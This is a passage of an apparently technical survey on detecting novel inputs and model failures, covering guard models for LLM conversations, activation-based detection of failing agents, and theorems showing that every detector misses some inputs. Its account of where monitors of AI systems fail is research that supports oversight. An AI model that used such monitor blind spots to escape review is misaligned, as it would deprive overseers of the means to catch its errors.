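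They are cautious about this because some of the test sets resemble each other, as the two on tool use do. As a control, they trained a separate guard model on each added set and counted a conversation as detected if any of the six relevant models flagged it. The detection rate averaged 47.0%, and on most sets the control did about as well as the single model trained on all six, so they conclude that diversity does not reliably help. But each of the control's six models may flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%, while the single model is limited to 1%. The comparison therefore probably understates the benefit of diverse data.

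Neither approach makes the monitor dependable. With both detectors, the 9-billion-parameter monitor still misses about six in ten unfamiliar failures on average, and nearly all of them in three of the seven sets. The detectors are still worth having if missed failures are harmful and people can review the extra alarms. Feng and colleagues did not test the detectors with a broadly trained guard model, the kind that companies use, so it is unknown how much the detectors would add to one.

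### Agents that fail silently

A language model agent, which carries out a task in several steps with software tools, can stop before finishing and still give a fluent, polite answer. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested whether a run's distance from successful runs reveals such failures. Their agents handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop, and the final state of the database showed whether a run had succeeded. Most failures were omissions, so the study concerns incompetence more than misbehaviour.

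The detector records the agent's activations $h_t$ just before each step and computes

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2,$$

where $d$ is the number of activations, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations over successful runs. The score of a run is its largest $z_t$. One odd step can therefore raise the score however long the run is, which avoids the dilution that weakens average perplexity. The maximum was nevertheless not the best way to combine the steps on most of their datasets.

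On 660 runs, of which 64 succeeded, the detector had an AUROC of 0.787. Counting the steps in each run, which requires no access to the model, gave 0.716. Feng and colleagues' benchmark lacks this comparison, although they did check that conversation length overlapped between their training and test data. A language model asked to judge whether each run had failed scored 0.433. Here too, the failures with the fewest outward signs were the hardest to detect. On failures in which no tool had returned an error, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.624 (confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720).

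About nine in ten runs in this collection failed, far more than a company would tolerate in a deployed agent. Naagarajan and Streif therefore calculated how many alarms would be genuine at lower failure rates, with a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs. If 5% of runs fail, a quarter of the alarms are genuine, and if 1% fail, only 6% are. That means that in 10,000 runs with a 1% failure rate, the detector would catch about 63 of the 100 failures and raise 990 false alarms. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the score to choose which runs people should review first.

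## What no detector can guarantee

A better score would catch more of the failures described so far, but whatever score it uses, every detector will miss some distribution of new inputs. Even a detector that caught every new input would still accept familiar inputs that the model gets wrong.

### New inputs inside the accepted region

Fix a detector and its threshold, and let $A$ be the set of inputs that it accepts. Now choose a new distribution $Q$ that places all of its probability inside $A$. The share of new inputs that the detector flags is

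$$1 - Q(A) = 0.$$

This proof doesn't depend on how the detector computes its score, so it holds for scores based on density, distance or ensemble disagreement. $Q$ can be as simple as one accepted image repeated endlessly, which is what a frozen camera sends. As long as familiar inputs vary at all, such a $Q$ differs from the familiar distribution, so the proof applies to every detector except one that rejects everything.

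This $Q$ fits one threshold, and the detector might catch it at another. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved a version of the result that holds at every threshold. Let $P$ be the familiar distribution and $\varphi(x)$ any score, even one that uses exact knowledge of $P$. If different inputs can share a score, one can build a new distribution by drawing inputs from $P$ and replacing them with others that have the same score. Scores under the new distribution are distributed exactly like those of familiar inputs, so the detector flags the same share of both at any threshold, and its AUROC is 0.5. Shared scores are hard to avoid because a score is a single number, while even a small colour picture contains 3,072 numbers.

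In their example, $P$ is a standard Gaussian in two dimensions and the score is the log-density, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Moving each point $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(z, z)$, with $z^2 = (x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$, preserves this distance. For instance, (3, 4) moves to about (3.54, 3.54), which is also 5 units from the origin. The new points all lie on a diagonal line, where a sample from $P$ almost never falls, yet no threshold on the density separates them from familiar points. A typicality test also fails, because it too depends only on the density.

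The score $|x_1 - x_2|$ would separate the two sets perfectly, since it is zero everywhere on the diagonal. But if 100 is added to both coordinates of every familiar point, the difference between the coordinates stays the same, so this score can't detect the change, while the density score easily can.

Every detector misses some novel inputs, but this does not mean that one kind of novelty escapes all detectors, or that a user will ever encounter any of the inputs a given detector misses.

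Every test also makes some errors when the familiar and new distributions can produce the same inputs, even if both distributions are fully known. For the earlier pair of Gaussians, $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$, the best rule sets the threshold at 1 and misclassifies 16% of inputs when both sources are equally common. Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the source of CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, so they attribute the density failures described earlier to inaccurate models. They concede that nobody can test this assumption.

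### The learnability theorems

A blind spot might matter less if the detector kept improving with more data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best available detector, given enough familiar examples. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version, adds results for AUROC.

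Their definitions extend the standard theory of supervised learning. A domain pairs a familiar distribution with an unfamiliar one, and a domain space is the set of domains that the algorithm has to handle. A hypothesis $h$ gives each input either one of the known labels or the label "OOD", and the hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$ contains the hypotheses that the algorithm may return. If a share $\alpha$ of the test inputs is OOD, the risk, or average loss from mistakes, is

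$$L_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,F(h) + \alpha\,M(h),$$

where $F(h)$ is the average loss on familiar inputs and $M(h)$ the average loss on OOD inputs.

Detection is learnable if some algorithm $\mathbf{A}$, which receives $n$ labelled familiar examples $S$ and no OOD examples, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[L_\alpha(\mathbf{A}(S)) - \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} L_\alpha(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0,$$

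for every domain in the space and every $\alpha$. The same $\epsilon(n)$ has to work for all of them.

For any fixed hypothesis, the risk is a straight line in $\alpha$. The training data contain no information about $\alpha$, so the algorithm cannot adapt to it. The lowest achievable risk must therefore also be a straight line:

$$\inf_{h} L_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h} F(h) + \alpha \inf_{h} M(h).$$

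Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition. They prove that learning is impossible without it and that it is sufficient for a single domain with unknown $\alpha$.

The linear condition fails when familiar and OOD inputs overlap. Suppose that familiar inputs are $a$ or $b$ with equal probability, OOD inputs are $b$ or $c$ with equal probability, and a fraction $\alpha$ of all inputs are OOD. A sensible rule accepts $a$ and flags $c$. Its risk is $\alpha/2$ if it accepts $b$ and $(1-\alpha)/2$ if it flags $b$, so the lowest possible risk is $\min(\alpha, 1-\alpha)/2$, which peaks at 0.25 when $\alpha = 0.5$. The linear condition would require the lowest risk to be zero for every $\alpha$, because accepting everything makes no mistakes on familiar inputs and flagging everything makes none on OOD inputs. If the algorithm accepts $b$ and 90% of inputs turn out to be OOD, its risk is 45%,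 whereas flagging $b$ would give 5%. If it flags $b$ and only 10% turn out to be OOD, its risk is also 45%.

An unlearnable problem can still allow a useful detector. In this example, ranking $a$ as most familiar, then $b$, then $c$ gives an AUROC of 0.875. But the algorithm cannot find a single rule that is nearly optimal for every share of OOD inputs.

If the domain space contains all possible domains, in-distribution and OOD data overlap in some of them, and detection is unlearnable for every hypothesis space that offers any real choice of what to flag. Even without overlap, detection is unlearnable under three conditions that ordinary neural networks tend to meet: each input is flagged by at least one hypothesis, there is no limit on how many inputs a hypothesis can accept, and the hypothesis space has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the hypotheses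 can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability in supervised learning, but it doesn't here because the OOD examples are missing from training.

Fang and colleagues also prove when detection can succeed. Their result covers fully connected networks, and detectors that apply a threshold to maximum softmax probability (MSP) or the energy score. If in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap, some architecture makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. With one known class, the architecture must be able to represent practically every way of dividing these images into accepted and flagged. Specifying one division takes about one bit per possible image, so no network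 that anyone could build would be large enough.

The more useful results apply to restricted sets of domains. If there are finitely many familiar distributions and the input space is bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each familiar distribution has one hypothesis that is nearly optimal both on its own data and on every OOD distribution that may accompany it. If OOD inputs always lie more than some distance $\tau$ from familiar ones, the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues approaches the best possible performance as data accumulate, provided that the input space is closed and bounded and the known classes are themselves learnable. Fang and colleagues treat this separated case as a model of far-OOD detection and leave near-OOD detection as an open question, because there the distributions may overlap.

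### Weaker assumptions

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes several of these requirements. It places no limit on the hypothesis space. It distinguishes uniform learnability, where one sample size suffices for every domain, from non-uniform learnability, where the sample size may depend on the domain. For far-OOD detection, it replaces the requirement of a closed and bounded input space with a limit on the diameter of the familiar region, and it drops that limit too for non-uniform learnability.

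Their first result, however, is that detection is not learnable, even in the non-uniform sense, if the only assumption is that the familiar and OOD distributions do not overlap. After any finite sample, infinitely many domains remain consistent with the data, and what is familiar in one may be OOD in another. This also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough for learnability whenever a perfect hypothesis exists for each domain. The counterexample uses rules that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. These rules have a VC dimension of only 1, but no finite sample of accepted numbers is enough to identify the exception.

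The table shows what different assumptions achieve when added to the absence of overlap.

| Additional assumption | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the domain | Learnable with one sample size for all domains |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of more than $\tau$ | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a bounded diameter |
| A smooth density for the familiar or the OOD data | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a bounded diameter |
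| A convex familiar region, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| A convex familiar region and a density for the familiar data | Yes | No, even with a bounded diameter |

If a gap separates familiar inputs from OOD ones, the detector can accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It then never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill in the familiar region. But making them rare may take an enormous number of examples. If each feature is divided into ten intervals, two features give 100 cells to fill and 512 features give $10^{512}$. Real data occupy a tiny part of that space, but a worst-case guarantee can't rely on this.

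The smoothness assumption makes some near-OOD detection possible. It requires a density $f$ to satisfy

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le C\,\lVert x-y\rVert^{\gamma}$$

for constants $C$ and $\gamma$ known in advance, which rules out sudden spikes. Suppose that the OOD data have such a density in one dimension, with $C = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. At a familiar point their density is zero, so within 0.1 of that point it is at most 0.2, and the whole interval contains at most 2% of the OOD data. Shrinking the radius to 0.01 reduces this to 0.02%. Accepting small enough neighbourhoods of the training examples therefore lets few OOD inputs through, although there is no gap.

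Accepting a convex region does not guarantee that a detector will recognise new familiar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a distribution on a disc that places nearly all of its probability on the circular edge. The convex hull of the training examples (the smallest convex region containing them) leaves out the parts of the edge between neighbouring examples, so a detector that accepts only the hull rejects almost all new familiar inputs, however many examples it has. If the familiar data have a density, the edge has zero probability and this problem disappears.

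### What a designer has to assume or sample

None of these theorems shows that detection fails in a given application. To show that, one would have to find inputs that the detector misses and give a reason to expect them. A designer can use the theorems to identify what to settle in advance. For example, a designer who relies on a gap must state how large it is and in which space. Every photograph of a dog may differ in its pixels from every photograph of a cat, but a detector that measures distance between features has no gap to rely on if the features overlap, as they did in Li and colleagues' small classifier. Familiar data alone cannot establish the gap, because they contain no information about how far away an unseen class will fall.

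The other option is to test a finished detector on a sample of new kinds of object. Suppose an engineer collects 19 and measures how often the detector catches each. If the next new kind comes from the same source as these 19, so that every ordering of the 20 is equally likely, the chance that the detector does worse on it than on all the others is at most one in 20. The impossibility theorems do not rule out this guarantee, because it depends on an assumption about the new inputs. It does not cover a kind of object that arises in some other way.

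Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers agree on which new distributions matter before comparing detectors, because the comparison is informative only then. When the new distribution $Q$ is known, the likelihood ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is the best possible score, but choosing one $Q$ means losing some ability to detect others. Outlier exposure makes this choice implicitly through the outliers used in training.

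### Errors that a perfect detector accepts

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested how much protection a detector would give if all of these assumptions held and it never made a mistake. Benchmarks label each image as familiar or OOD, so the researchers used those labels to simulate a perfect detector. They then counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught.

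The study used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as familiar data and paired each with nine out-of-distribution sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained familiar images with altered brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the classifier fail. Testing every pairing on two network architectures, ResNet and DenseNet, gave 54 scenarios.

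On the new classes, the median recall of errors was below 0.93, so the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in at least half of those 18 scenarios. All the missed errors were on familiar images. Recall was even lower for altered and adversarial images, and the detector also rejected many of these that the classifier had labelled correctly. That cannot happen with new classes, because none of the classifier's labels is correct for them.

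The recall figure depends heavily on how common novelty is. If new classes make up a share $\pi$ of the inputs and the classifier gets a share $e$ of familiar inputs wrong, a perfect detector catches

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,e}$$

of all errors. With $e = 5\%$, this is 95% when half the inputs are new but only 17% when 1% are. Benchmarks pair a whole test set with a whole foreign dataset, so they contain far more novelty than most deployed systems encounter. In ordinary use, a perfect detector might therefore catch a much smaller share of the errors than the experiment suggests.

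On altered images, even a perfect OOD detector can have the opposite problem of rejecting many inputs that the classifier gets right. Guérin and colleagues report that the accuracy of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 falls from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. If a test contains equal numbers of original images and images at a factor of 3, a perfect detector rejects all the brightened ones and catches 88% of the classifier's errors, but the classifier is right on 55% of the rejected images. It is also unclear whether images at a factor of 2 should count as OOD, since the classifier still gets four out of five right.

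Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate monitors by the errors they catch. They compared six established monitors and found that the monitors ranked differently on OOD detection than on error detection. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training examples and flags anything outside them. It had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD inputs.

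They also found a simple improvement, which is to leave out misclassified training images when fitting the monitor. This raised its average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision. Even a well-trained network misclassifies some of its own training images, 127 of 50,000 in one case, and these tend to be outliers that stretch the boxes. Leaving them out would make no sense for OOD detection, since they are as much a part of the training data as the other images.

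### Detecting wrong answers directly

Failure detection, also called misclassification detection, aims to separate a model's wrong answers from its right ones. Some methods for this also detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (Shao, Song and Ermon, 2020) found that errors tend to occur where a density model of the classifier's features assigns low probability. Such a score can catch some errors on familiar inputs, but an OOD benchmark counts those detections as false alarms.

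But a score that improves OOD detection can make failure detection worse. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared four scores on networks that recognize human actions from video and optical flow (a record of how each part of the picture moves). The table shows each score's AUROC, in percent, for separating right answers from wrong ones on four video datasets.

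| Score | HMDB51 | EPIC-Kitchens | HAC | Kinetics-600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 85.7 | 76.9 | 85.1 | 81.3 |
| Energy | 85.0 | 76.7 | 84.8 | 80.1 |
| Entropy | 87.9 | 76.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 |
| MSP | 88.3 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 87.3 |

MSP beats energy by 7 points on Kinetics-600, although energy is newer and often better for OOD detection. This agrees with the earlier comparison on ImageNet-OOD, where MSP was best at catching wrong answers. But on EPIC-Kitchens, all four scores are within half a point of each other.

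At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, even MSP accepted between 52% and 77% of the wrong ones, depending on the collection. The same paper's new training method, which encourages the combined network to be at least as confident as the separate video and motion networks, improved AUROC by at most 1.6 points over the best earlier method. The paper also cites earlier work in which outlier exposure did not help failure detection, because it lowers confidence on familiar inputs in a way that makes the scores for right and wrong answers more similar.

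For a classifier with only two possible answers, perfect failure detection is at least as hard as the original task, which is a reason to expect slow progress. If a detector found all of the classifier's errors without a false alarm, reversing every flagged answer would produce a perfect classifier. A detector that relies on the classifier's own features also misses any difference those features leave out, so it may need another source of information, such as a second network.

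### Answering only some questions

Selective prediction puts a failure detector to use. The system answers when a score $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $t$ and otherwise abstains, perhaps by passing the case to a person. Two quantities describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = P(s(x) \ge t), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P(\text{wrong} \mid s(x) \ge t).$$

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If it abstains on the 100 questions with the lowest scores, and 60 of those would have been errors, it makes 40 errors in the remaining 900 answers, and its error rate falls from 10% to 4.4%. The error rate after abstention is what a user of the system most needs to know, but an OOD benchmark doesn't measure it.

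Raising the threshold further does not always help, because it removes the most confident errors last. If the model answers 400 of the questions with more than 99% confidence and gets 20 of them wrong, restricting it to those answers raises the error rate to 5%. In the games that KataGo lost to its adversary, its estimate of its own chance of winning would usually have passed even a strict threshold until just before the capture.

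Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a selective system for finding people in photographs. They labelled each training image unsafe if an existing object detector, YOLOv8, missed anyone in it, then trained a monitor on these labels. The monitor compares YOLOv8's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network trained without labels, and rejects an image when the two disagree.

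Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in the test photographs. It found 84.5% of those in the photographs that the new monitor accepted. When three OOD detectors adapted to the same task were used instead, it found only about 65%, so rejecting unfamiliar photographs barely helped. Most of the missed people were evidently in photographs that these detectors did not flag as unfamiliar.

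Some of the improvement may come from rejecting crowded photographs. The test images contain four people on average, and YOLOv8 is more likely to miss someone when there are more people in the picture. The measure also excludes people in rejected images, whom some other safeguard still has to protect. In the images that the monitor classified as safe, YOLOv8 still missed about 15% of the people.

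The advantage largely disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of picture. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather, YOLOv8 found an average of 34.2% of the people in images that the new monitor accepted, compared with 32.8% in images accepted using nearest-neighbour distance. On sketches and handmade objects, nearest-neighbour distance did better. These averages do not support the abstract's claim of "large margins" over OOD detectors on such pictures. A monitor trained on past failures can recognize similar ones, but it protects no better against an entirely new kind of failure than any other detector does.

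For familiar inputs, selective prediction does allow a guarantee. If an engineer fixes the threshold, checks 300 fresh familiar answers that pass it and finds no errors, the selective risk on such inputs is below 1% with 95% confidence. For new inputs, there is no sample to check. The share of all inputs on which the system gives a wrong answer is

$$W = (1-\pi)\,w_{\text{in}} + \pi\, w_{\text{out}},$$

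where $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ are the shares of familiar and new inputs that it answers wrongly. Suppose that $w_{\text{in}}$ is 2% and nothing is known about $w_{\text{out}}$. If 1% of inputs are new, $W$ lies between 1.98% and 2.98%, and most of the wrong answers concern familiar inputs. If 20% are new, it could be anywhere from 1.6% to 21.6%.
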